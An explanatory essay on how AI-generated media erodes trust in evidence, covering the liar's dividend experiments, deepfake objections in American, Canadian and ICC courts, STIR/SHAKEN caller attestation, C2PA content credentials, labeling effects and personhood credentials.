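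People have little basis for suspecting that a program wrote a text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 people judged whether a person or a program had written profiles for work, dating and holiday rentals, and only 50 to 52 per cent of their judgements were right. They tended to take contractions, the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human author, though a program can easily produce all three. An honest person who writes formally therefore looks more suspicious than a program that mentions family.

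Such mistakes can have legal consequences. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of faking a video of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had judged the video by eye, and forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had altered it.

Schools and universities have often turned to software meant to detect AI-written text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven such programs on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them, but they made very few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. The programs looked for predictable wording, which is also typical of people with a small vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native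 speakers' essays, the rate fell to about 12 per cent, so a student who had written honestly could have avoided suspicion by using AI.

These detectors are old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But even a low error rate produces many false accusations when a university checks everyone. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, switched off its detector, made by the software company Turnitin. Turnitin put the rate of false accusations at about 1 per cent, and Vanderbilt calculated that the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before.

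The share of accused students who are innocent depends on how many cheat. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If students used AI for a tenth of the 75,000 papers, the detector would flag 6,000 AI-written papers and 675 honest ones, so about one accusation in ten would be false. If they used it for only one paper in a hundred, the detector would flag 600 AI-written papers and about 740 honest ones, and a university that treated every flag as proof would punish more honest students than cheats.

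## Can the guilty profit by calling real evidence fake?

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend." They argued in 2019 that when the public learns convincing forgeries are easy to make, people begin to doubt genuine recordings as well. In their view, that doubt makes people more willing to believe a guilty person who says the evidence against him is fake.

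Most Americans have heard of deepfakes. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) that 22 per cent of the Americans they surveyed in February 2021 had never heard of software that makes fake videos. The figure was 8 per cent in a second survey in November 2022. There is also evidence of growing doubt, since a printed warning about deepfakes made more Americans think that a genuine clip of Mitt Romney was fake.

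Whether a denial becomes more believable also depends on how often guilty people deny real evidence. Suppose a voter thinks that 10 of every 1,000 damaging recordings of politicians are fake. Innocent politicians always deny a fake, and half of the guilty ones deny a real recording. The voter expects 505 denials, of which 10 are true, so she gives each denial a 2 per cent chance of being true. If news about deepfakes persuades her that 200 of the 1,000 are fake, she expects 600 denials and thinks that one in three is true. A guilty politician now gets some benefit of the doubt, even if the real number of fakes is still 10.

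If the other guilty politicians notice this and start denying everything, the voter hears 1,000 denials and learns nothing from them. She still thinks one recording in five is fake, so the guilty keep part of their gain. Innocent politicians are worse off, because she used to give their denials a one-in-three chance of being true and now gives them one in five.

### Five experiments with real scandals

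Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented one that called the story false or the video a deepfake.

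The statement came in two versions. One was meant to create uncertainty, with the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other was meant to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. Participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and give money to the politician. Two of the experiments used both text and video.

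| Gain in support compared with silence, in standard deviations | Sowing uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Written report, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Written report, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Across the four experiments that compared denial with silence, the average gain after a written report was 0.17 for sowing uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying supporters. In February 2021, about 44 per cent of people who read the report and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial.

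The researchers had expected the appeal to supporters to work mainly on members of the politician's own party. It raised support most among them, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised support among members of the opposing party by 0.17. The gain among opponents may not have won many votes, because the typical opponent only moved from strongly disagreeing to disagreeing with statements of support.

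The evidence that people believed the lie is less clear. In one of the November 2022 experiments, 44 per cent of people who saw no response thought the politician had really made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who read a denial. Earlier experiments asked about belief less precisely and found no clear change. Some participants may have believed the story and still admired a politician who fought back.

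The denials did not clearly reduce trust in the media compared with silence. But only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who saw no denial trusted the media, and one statement from one politician may be too little to lower that share. Years of such statements could have a larger effect.

The remaining experiment compared three replies to a written report. Blaming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but by only 0.06 more than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The 0.06 difference could be due to chance. This complicates Chesney and Citron's argument, because if "I never said it" works about as well as "it's fake", politicians may be benefiting from an old kind of lie that doesn't depend on new technology. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may themselves work better now that people know about fakes. Their experiments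 can't separate these explanations, because nobody ran the same test before deepfakes existed.

Written reports are also a weak test of the argument, which is about recordings. The researchers removed most signs of where each story came from, and it is fairly sensible to doubt a transcript from an unknown source. The video tests are closer to the situation Chesney and Citron feared, but the denials mostly failed there, perhaps partly because of their wording. The politician only had to call a written report false, but to deny a video he had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more specific and less likely accusation.

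### Why a German experiment found a large effect for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, reached a different conclusion. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement calling the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

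Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. The two politicians in the study averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the claim were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video. As in the American experiments, general trust in the media did not clearly change.

| | Schiff and colleagues' video tests | Grohmann and colleagues |
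|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Participants | About 3,400 Americans | 182 people in a German sample |
| Video | Offensive or embarrassing remarks | Slurred speech |
| Politicians | Former, some of the clips familiar | Little known to participants |
| Compared with | Silence | An apology |
| Gain from claiming a deepfake | None in three of four tests, 0.14 standard deviations in the other | About one standard deviation |

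Much of the gap between the studies probably comes from what each compared the denial with. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed that it happened, and people will think less of his leadership. The German result therefore reflects both the benefit of lying and the damage done by confessing. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about a sixth of the difference in ratings came from participants' doubts about the video. That part is 0.16 standard deviations, close to the one clear gain in the American video tests.

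The clips matter as well. Grohmann and colleagues note that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. It is also easier to blame tampering for slurred speech than for a complete offensive sentence.

The dates may matter too, because by 2024 anyone could use an AI image generator and deepfakes were often in the news. This would fit the American results, where denial failed against video in 2021 and partly succeeded in late 2022. But the later American experiment ran just after an election, when people may have been more willing to back their party. An experiment that used the same clips to compare silence, an apology and a deepfake claim could settle much of this. For now, it is reasonable to think that calling a real video a deepfake can work, and that the benefit over saying nothing is small.

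### What could shrink the dividend

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, has argued that the liar's dividend may shrink. An extra test in the American study supports this. According to Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, some participants also read a statement debunking the politician's claim, and this effectively removed the benefit. The other participants heard only from the liar, so the main results apply to cases where nobody rebuts the politician's claim.

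A correction can help only if people see it. If it completely undoes a lie's effect on those who see it, but only a third of the audience does, the liar's gain falls from 0.19 standard deviations to about 0.13. Schiff and colleagues warn in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that some people don't look for fact-checks or don't trust those who write them. Labels on AI-made material could also help, but people would have to understand them and trust the companies behind them, and nobody has yet made marks that can't be removed.

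A liar should also face a penalty if exposed. If a debunked denial leaves a politician no worse off than silence, he may as well try it. But if a successful lie would gain him 10 points of support and an exposed one would lose him 20, lying benefits him on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. Voters and parties would have to impose that penalty, and strong supporters may not want to.

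Schiff and colleagues also recommend teaching the public about deepfakes, though they admit that this can add to distrust.

### Liars and honest doubters

Politicians were calling genuine material fake before most people could make a deepfake. They needed only an audience that thought forgery was possible. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. The same year, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, answered an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days".

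The public can also doubt genuine material without trying to protect anyone. When Gabon's government released a video that showed the country's president in good health, an allegation that it was a deepfake helped set off an unsuccessful military coup. In March 2026, people doubted a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Such doubt harms the leader and anyone who relies on the video to find out what is going on.

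A sincere doubter may change his mind when he sees another recording of the same event or hears from a witness. A liar already knows the truth, so more evidence won't change what he says unless it makes the lie hurt him more than it helps. His claim also gives sincere people a reason to doubt, and their doubts make his claim look respectable.

Bystanders often can't tell whether someone who calls a recording fake is lying. People disputed whether videos that appeared to implicate a Malaysian deputy minister and a Brazilian governor in sex scandals were genuine. Treating every claim of forgery as a lie would be unfair to the victims of real forgeries. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a person who was indicted in federal court in Texas because an informant had given the government fabricated audiovisual material. The government later dropped the case, and a court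 sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI produced the material, but the accused could truthfully have called it fake.

### "Deepfake" objections in court

Judges have so far seen few disputes of this kind. The US Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, published a survey of 931 judges in March 2026. Only 15 of them, or 1.6 per cent, had faced a deepfake issue, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The figure can't include fakes that nobody questioned, and it doesn't show how often the disputed evidence was real. It also leaves out cases that people settled or never brought because they expected the other side to call their evidence fake.

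The survey reported in Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* suggests that most American federal courts would reject a liar's unsupported objection that real evidence is a deepfake.

Under the current authentication rule, Rule 901, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from someone who was there is often enough. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft addition, Rule 901(c), for claims that generative AI made some or all of an item. The party making the claim would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI was used in this way. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine.

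That second step requires much more than the present rule. Suppose a woman sues over a threatening phone call, and her sister testifies that she knows the caller's voice. Her testimony would normally be enough to let the jury hear the recording. Under the draft, it usually would not be enough if the defendant produced real evidence of cloning, because a good clone could fool the sister too.

In May 2026 the committee that drafts these rules decided not to change Rule 901 for now, because courts had so few examples of the problem. It kept the draft so it could act quickly if deepfakes became common, and planned to consult technical experts and lawyers at its autumn meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI evidence. Federal courts still use the old, easier standard.

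Judges can already stop lawyers from spreading general doubt. Furman cites a 2019 appeal, *United States v. Peterson*, in which the court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, and a federal court in New York then overturned the judgment.

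The plaintiff in *Lee* got a remedy only after losing once. A jury also can't easily forget a suggestion it has heard, so the draft rule would generally make lawyers give notice of a deepfake claim before trial.

In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council published similar guidance for judges on what it calls the "deepfake defence". Lee explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that judges should decide on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismissing it out of hand. In the 2025 case *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had altered police body-camera footage. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* that lawyers expect more of these accusations.

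### Who pays to prove that a recording is real

A false objection can succeed without convincing anybody. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for $3,000 over water damage and has photographs on her phone. She has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so her claim is worth $1,800 on average. The landlord says the photographs look AI-generated, which cuts her chance to 20 per cent unless she pays an expert $2,000 to examine them. If the expert restores her chance to 60 per cent, her claim is again worth $1,800, but she loses $200 on average after paying the fee. She does better without the expert, though her claim is then worth only $600. The objection saves the landlord $1,200 on average.

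A company that sues for $3 million can easily afford the same expert. The tenant is worse off because her claim is small and her landlord can object for free. If courts made parties who raised baseless objections pay for the expert, the landlord would have to be more careful about objecting, but an honest landlord with real doubts might be afraid to raise them.

Testing everything in advance would be worse. If 20 of 1,000 such disputes involved a fake photograph, and each fake would cost somebody $3,000, perfect tests on all 1,000 would cost $2 million and prevent $60,000 in losses. Tan and colleagues argue that courts should treat all visual evidence as open to challenge, and suggest combining trained people, AI screening and records of a picture's origin. In their study, people and AI models made largely different mistakes, so using both should catch more fakes. This may not help the tenant,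 because AI models miss so many of the best fakes that a clean result for her photographs would prove very little.

Fakes reach the courts, and someone has to pay to detect them. Tan and colleagues mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised the side that submitted it. Making objections hard to raise protects a poor person with a genuine recording but hurts one facing a fake. Under the draft American rule, a defendant such as the one in Texas might need an expert just to show that there was something to investigate.

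### War crimes evidence

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, depends heavily on recordings made by people who were not investigators. Its 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied on social media videos of alleged executions. Such videos may survive when the witnesses are dead or in hiding. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines what the court should do if an accused person says such a video is fake. No ICC judges have yet ruled on a fully argued objection of this kind.

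Dashti proposes that whoever offers a video should first explain where it came from and how they kept it, with more detail for more important videos. Anyone who objects should then give a concrete reason to doubt that particular video, beyond the fact that videos can be deepfaked. If the reason is good enough, the judges would choose a proportionate response, such as ordering the release of the original file, hearing an expert or giving the video less weight. They would exclude it only in exceptional cases.

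The objector would not have to prove anything, because the court's founding treaty forbids making an accused person disprove the evidence against him. Dashti compares the requirement to the court's rule that the defence must give notice of an alibi, which helps organise the trial without making the accused prove his innocence. This test is easier for the objector than the draft American rule, which requires evidence of fabrication at the outset. It would be easier still where the prosecution held the original file and the defence had never seen it.

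The plan's weak point is that a concrete reason is easy to find. Dashti accepts a missing original file or unexplained compression as a possible ground for closer review. But messaging apps routinely compress videos and strip out time and location data, and people in a war lose their phones. A lawyer could find such a reason to question almost any genuine video from a conflict. The plan would therefore do little to prevent strategic objections, and its success would depend on judges choosing inexpensive checks, such as asking for an investigator's notes, which costs far less than sending a file to a laboratory.

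Even careful investigators can't answer every objection. They can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to show that a video hasn't changed since they collected it. But the hash doesn't prove that the video was genuine when someone first uploaded it. Cameras that sign their recordings could help in future, but most people who film a war have ordinary phones, and Dashti argues that judges should not normally count a missing signature against their footage.

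When a video is called fake, the best remaining evidence is often the testimony of the person who filmed it. A large prosecution office can pay for experts and satellite images to support a video, while a local journalist or a victims' group may have only that person's word. Giving the court that person's name could expose them to the people they filmed. Dashti recommends that investigators record their methods in a form they can disclose without endangering witnesses. But if the accused insists on questioning whoever made the video, a witness who passed it on anonymously may have to choose between coming forward and leaving the accusation of forgery unanswered.

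## How do caller authentication and signed media work, and how well?

A witness would have less need to come forward if a video carried reliable proof of its origin. Phone companies, email providers and camera makers have all built systems that use digital signatures to supply such proof. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If somebody changes the message or signs with a different key, the check fails. A valid signature shows whose key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer can still be lying.

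### One call through STIR/SHAKEN

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate caller ID numbers. In 2019, Congress ordered them to adopt it, and with some exceptions they had to have it running on their internet-based networks by June 2023.

Suppose a clinic calls a patient. The clinic's phone company (the originating provider) creates a digital token that contains the clinic's number and the provider's name. The provider adds an attestation, which is one of three grades for how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to use the number. The FCC sets out the grades in a package of proposals from May 2026.

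| Attestation | Provider knows its customer | Provider has verified the customer's right to the number |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No |

The provider signs the token and sends it with the call. The patient's phone company checks the signature, and can show a green tick on the patient's screen or use the grade when deciding which calls to block or label as spam. Providers need a certificate to sign calls. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that sets the rules for certificates, counts more than 1,900 participating providers.

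An A attestation means only that a provider vouches for the caller's right to use a number. A scammer who rents a number has that right, so his calls can properly get an A. The attestation also covers only the provider's direct customer. If that customer resells phone service, the provider may know nothing about the person calling.

Providers can also give an A to callers who have no right to the number they display. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed somebody else's number, but Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of them an A because its customer had certified that it was entitled to use the numbers it displayed. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle the case.

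### How much an A tells the receiver

TransNexus, which sells software for signing and screening calls, collects figures from hundreds of phone companies. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), robocalls made up 1.6 per cent of calls with an A, 3.8 per cent of those with a B and 7.8 per cent of those with a C. Calls with a C were almost five times as likely to be robocalls as calls with an A. But blocking every call with a C would also block about 12 other calls for each robocall, and some of the blocked robocalls would be useful, such as pharmacy reminders.

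In comments that the FCC cites, TransUnion gave a much more alarming figure, saying that 89.4 per cent of calls from the ten most prolific sources of robocalls carried an A. The number comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), which chose the ten providers by the share of their signed calls that were robocalls, so a small provider that carries mostly robocalls can make the list ahead of a large one that carries many more of them. The figure also covers all the calls these providers signed, including any that weren't robocalls.

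The figure is also unstable. It fell to 27.2 per cent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), when most of the ten providers' calls received B-level (partial) attestation, and was back up a month later in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*.

| Month | All calls that arrived signed | Calls signed by the ten providers that got an A |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 38.0% | 89.4% |
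| November 2025 | 43.5% | 27.2% |
| December 2025 | 44.4% | 88.1% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 71% |

Even a steady 89.4 per cent wouldn't prove that these providers broke the rules, since robocallers can rent their own numbers. Calls from invalid numbers are better evidence, because nobody has the right to use such a number and any A given to one is either mistaken or dishonest. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8 per cent of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave one to 57 per cent.

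The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or B attestation. Including the B calls makes this weaker evidence of wrong attestations, because a provider that gives a B doesn't claim to have verified the number. The FCC acknowledged that some attestations are wrong in its second triennial report on the system, in December 2025, and warned that these can also lead phone companies to block or label the wrong calls.

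### Calls that lose their signatures

A call can leave the clinic with a valid A attestation and reach the patient with no signature, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology. Older equipment anywhere along the route strips the signature out, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. VON (2025), a trade group for internet calling, cites an industry estimate that more than 60 per cent of signed calls lose their attestation on the way.

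The loss falls mainly on customers of small phone companies. According to TNS, 85 per cent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller ones. In August 2026, 45 per cent of all calls arrived unsigned, the lowest share TransNexus had recorded. Anyone who treated a missing signature as a sign of fraud would suspect nearly half of all calls.

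TransNexus suspects that some providers deliberately route calls through the old equipment to hide which company let the calls onto the network. The FCC's May 2026 proposals would forbid this where a newer route is available. They would also make phone companies block unsigned calls that reach them over internet connections, with exceptions for emergency services. The FCC acknowledges that this blocking could push dishonest providers to use old equipment for all their calls. A separate 2025 proposal would give companies with older networks two years to upgrade or find another way to authenticate calls.

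### Why providers are generous with As

An originating provider has a conflict of interest because it decides which attestation its own paying customers get. If it questions a customer who places a million calls a day, it may lose that customer to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, told the FCC that these providers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity", though Numeracle has an interest in saying this because it would like companies other than the providers to do the vetting.

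The FCC has proposed a standard fine of $1,000 for each call with an improper attestation. If a provider earns a tenth of a cent per call, one fine cancels the profit on a million calls. The fine should therefore deter providers even if the FCC punishes only a few bad calls in every million. But a company with few assets may not be deterred, because it can close without paying and reopen under another name.

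A few carriers seem to be responsible for most illegal calls. ZipDX, a conferencing firm that campaigns against robocalls, analysed suspect calls and found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal ones. Removing those carriers' right to sign calls might do more than new rules for everyone else. But STI-GA told the FCC that it had never permanently removed a provider on its own initiative, except for failing to pay fees or report revenue. It says that some providers accused of improper attestations corrected the problem.

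Even a false A-level attestation has some use, because the signature identifies the provider that gave it. Investigators tracing a scam call can start with that provider instead of working backwards through every network that carried the call. This helps people the scammer would have called later more than the person receiving the current call.

### From verified numbers to verified names

A verified number doesn't help a patient who doesn't recognise it, but branded calling can. Under one method, Rich Call Data, the originating provider puts the caller's name, and sometimes a logo and the reason for the call, in the signed token so that nobody can change them on the way. Someone still has to check that a caller who registers as "City Hospital" is the hospital. If the phone company does the checking, it has the same conflict of interest as it does with attestations.

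American phones can already show callers' names from older databases, but these are often inaccurate. In October 2025, the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* proposed that phone companies that show customers when a number is verified, for example with a green tick, must also show a verified name. It also proposed marking calls from abroad. The name requirement would keep anonymous scammers from seeming credible because of a tick, though companies could comply by no longer showing the tick.

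In April 2026 the FCC proposed stricter checks on phone companies' customers. In May it proposed checks on "upstream providers", the companies that pass calls to another phone company. The company receiving the calls would have to collect and check the names and identity documents of each upstream provider's owners, and refuse calls from any provider likely to be a source of illegal ones. These rules would take effect at least a year after the FCC published a final version. In July, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) still described both sets of checks as proposals.

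The commission has since taken the narrower step of restricting direct access to phone numbers, which does not verify who is calling. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the commission voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting American numbers directly. Internet phone companies that want direct access will also need new national-security certifications, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

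Stricter checks also burden honest callers. A women's refuge may not want its name to appear on a resident's phone, and a small business has to hand over documents that a criminal could steal from the phone company. Callers who don't fit the system may get a low grade through no fault of their own. A relay service for deaf people told the FCC that this would happen to its users.

### Britain chose a simpler check

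Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, decided in February 2024 not to require a system like STIR/SHAKEN for the time being. It relies instead on a rule that phone companies should block most calls from abroad that display a British landline number. A network can detect that a call came in over an international connection, so this check doesn't depend on the scammer's phone company being honest.

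TalkTalk, one of the first companies to use this kind of blocking, reported a 65 per cent drop in complaints about scam calls. That is encouraging for a cheap measure, but the figure comes from one company and measures complaints, not losses. Scammers could also switch to displaying British mobile numbers, which networks let through because the caller might be a British customer abroad. In November 2025 the main mobile networks promised to close that gap within a year. This blocking also can't stop a scammer who rents a British number.

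France enforces call signatures more strictly than the United States does. Since October 2024, French phone companies have had to cut off calls that lack the required authentication. If American companies had cut off every unsigned call in August 2026, they would have lost 45% of calls, so a strict rule isn't practical until nearly all legitimate calls arrive signed.

### What email authentication achieved

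Email providers have applied the same idea more widely. The owner of a domain such as clinic.org publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (under a standard called SPF), a public key for checking signatures (DKIM), and instructions for handling mail that fails both checks, such as putting it in the junk folder (DMARC).

Google reported that after it began requiring authentication from bulk senders in 2024, Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a fall of 65 per cent. Some of those messages were fraudulent, and others came from honest senders who later set up authentication, so the figure doesn't measure how much fraud the rule prevented. A scammer can register a domain such as clinic-results.org and pass every check, because the mail does come from that domain.

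### One photograph through C2PA

The main system for pictures, video and sound is C2PA, a technical standard named after the coalition that maintains it. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition in 2021. The coalition calls the signed record attached to a file "Content Credentials".

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a protest with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a short code, or hash, from the image and puts it in a record with details such as the camera model and the time. It then signs the record with a key stored inside the camera and saves the signed record in the image file.

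The photographer then crops the picture and brightens it in an editing program. The program adds a second record that refers to the first, lists the changes and contains a hash of the new version. It signs this record with its own key. A newspaper can open the file in a checking tool, which recomputes the hash, tests the signatures and looks up whether they belong to approved companies. The newspaper sees which camera took the picture and which edits the program recorded. If somebody had painted out a police officer with software that doesn't support the standard, the hash would no longer match.

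All this establishes the file's history, but it doesn't prove that the protest happened where the caption claims. A signing camera pointed at a screen will also sign a picture of a fake. Some Sony cameras record depth information to expose this trick, because a screen is flat.

Uploading the picture to social media often destroys the record, because platforms usually compress images and delete the data attached to them. A screenshot doesn't copy that data either. The newspaper's readers then see an unsigned picture, even though the photographer did everything right. An invisible watermark can point to a stored copy of the record, but only if the watermark survives and the platform looks for it.

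### Adoption and failures

Leica released the first camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every photograph taken with the standard camera app. OpenAI, Google and Adobe also attach credentials to pictures their AI systems make. Thousands of organisations have joined Adobe's initiative to promote the standard, but membership costs little and is a poor measure of how many of the pictures people see still have their credentials.

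Tests suggest that social media platforms often fail to label AI-generated media. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to see this. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-made items across several platforms that year, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of them.

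Signing cameras can fail as well. In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III would sign an image it hadn't taken. He loaded an unsigned picture onto the camera and used its multiple-exposure feature, which combines several shots, to produce a file with a valid signature. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so photographers who had used them honestly lost their proof too.

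Labels can also mislead people about genuine pictures. In 2024 photographers complained that Instagram had labelled their real photographs "Made with AI" because they had used an AI tool to remove a speck or a small object. The record of the edit was accurate, but the label didn't show how small the edit was. Meta, which owns Instagram, changed the wording to "AI info".

### What the law requires

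Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer AI generators to mark the output in a way that software can detect, and has generally required people who use AI to make a deepfake to say so. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give companies with generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks.

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day in August. Makers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users must embed hidden marks in the output, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any origin data that comes with a file and follows a recognised standard, and must not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer Californian customers a way to sign what they record.

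The platform rule addresses the weakest point in the photographer's example. But no disclosure rule will make a swindler add a mark, and he can use a free model that doesn't add one. As honest companies label their output more reliably, people may become more likely to assume that an unlabelled fake is real.

### What labels do to belief

Experiments suggest that people make this assumption. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. Participants believed the marked headlines less, but they rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than a control group did. They seem to have inferred that somebody had checked the unmarked headlines.

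Labels for AI-made pictures can have a similar effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, tested them on more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Participants relied on the labels too much. They became less willing to believe true claims that came with a labelled AI picture. They also became more willing to believe false claims that came with an unlabelled photograph, even though a genuine photograph doesn't make the claim beside it true.

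The same thing happens with text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false, and whether a person or a program had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants mostly assumed that a program had written the whole article with no human involved, so a more precise label might lower the ratings less.

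These experiments labelled the suspicious items. C2PA instead marks genuine photographs, which could make people trust unmarked genuine ones less. Pennycook and colleagues found a hint of this in their second experiment. When they also put "verified" marks on some true headlines, the unmarked false headlines no longer gained credibility, and people believed them slightly less than the control group did. Readers who can't tell true headlines from false ones would presumably believe unmarked true headlines less too.

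*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023) tested origin records by showing 595 Americans and Britons a mock social media feed with and without them. The records helped people doubt deceptive pictures and videos, but when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people disbelieved honest ones too. Outside the laboratory, stripped records, revoked certificates and old editing software could all cause the same disbelief.

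Some of this distrust would be reasonable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 striking photographs are genuine and none is signed, so each has a 10 per cent chance of being fake. If photographers sign 810 of the genuine ones and nobody manages to sign a fake, the remaining unsigned photographs are 90 genuine and 100 fake, so more than half are fake. A careful viewer now has good reason to doubt the 90 honest photographers, even though they haven't changed anything. They are likely to be people who have old phones or who removed the record because it could have identified them to the police.

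Few genuine pictures are signed today, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. A viewer who treats unsigned pictures as fake is still practising blanket distrust. No experiment has yet followed people for months on a platform where most genuine pictures are signed.

### Proving that someone is a person

Cameras can sign photos and phone companies can sign calls, but a stranger who opens an account on a website often has no one to vouch for them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Personhood credentials* that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give a credential to anyone it confirms is a real person who hasn't already received one. The holder could then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name or which credential it is. The website could limit each person to one account, and two websites couldn't compare records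 to find out that they had the same visitor.

The credential is useful because it lets a service limit each person to one account and cap that account's messages to strangers. Without such limits, a few swindlers can send as many messages as everyone else combined, so the limits would greatly reduce swindlers' share of messages. The credential doesn't show that its holder is honest, or even that a person wrote a particular message, because people can let a program use their account.

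Privacy is the most common objection. The issuer has to check people, and some methods are intrusive. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's eyes to make sure nobody registers twice. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected there without valid consent. Supporters reply that the cryptography prevents websites from tracking people and that the issuer need not keep the scan. The second point is weaker, because users have to trust the issuer to delete the data.

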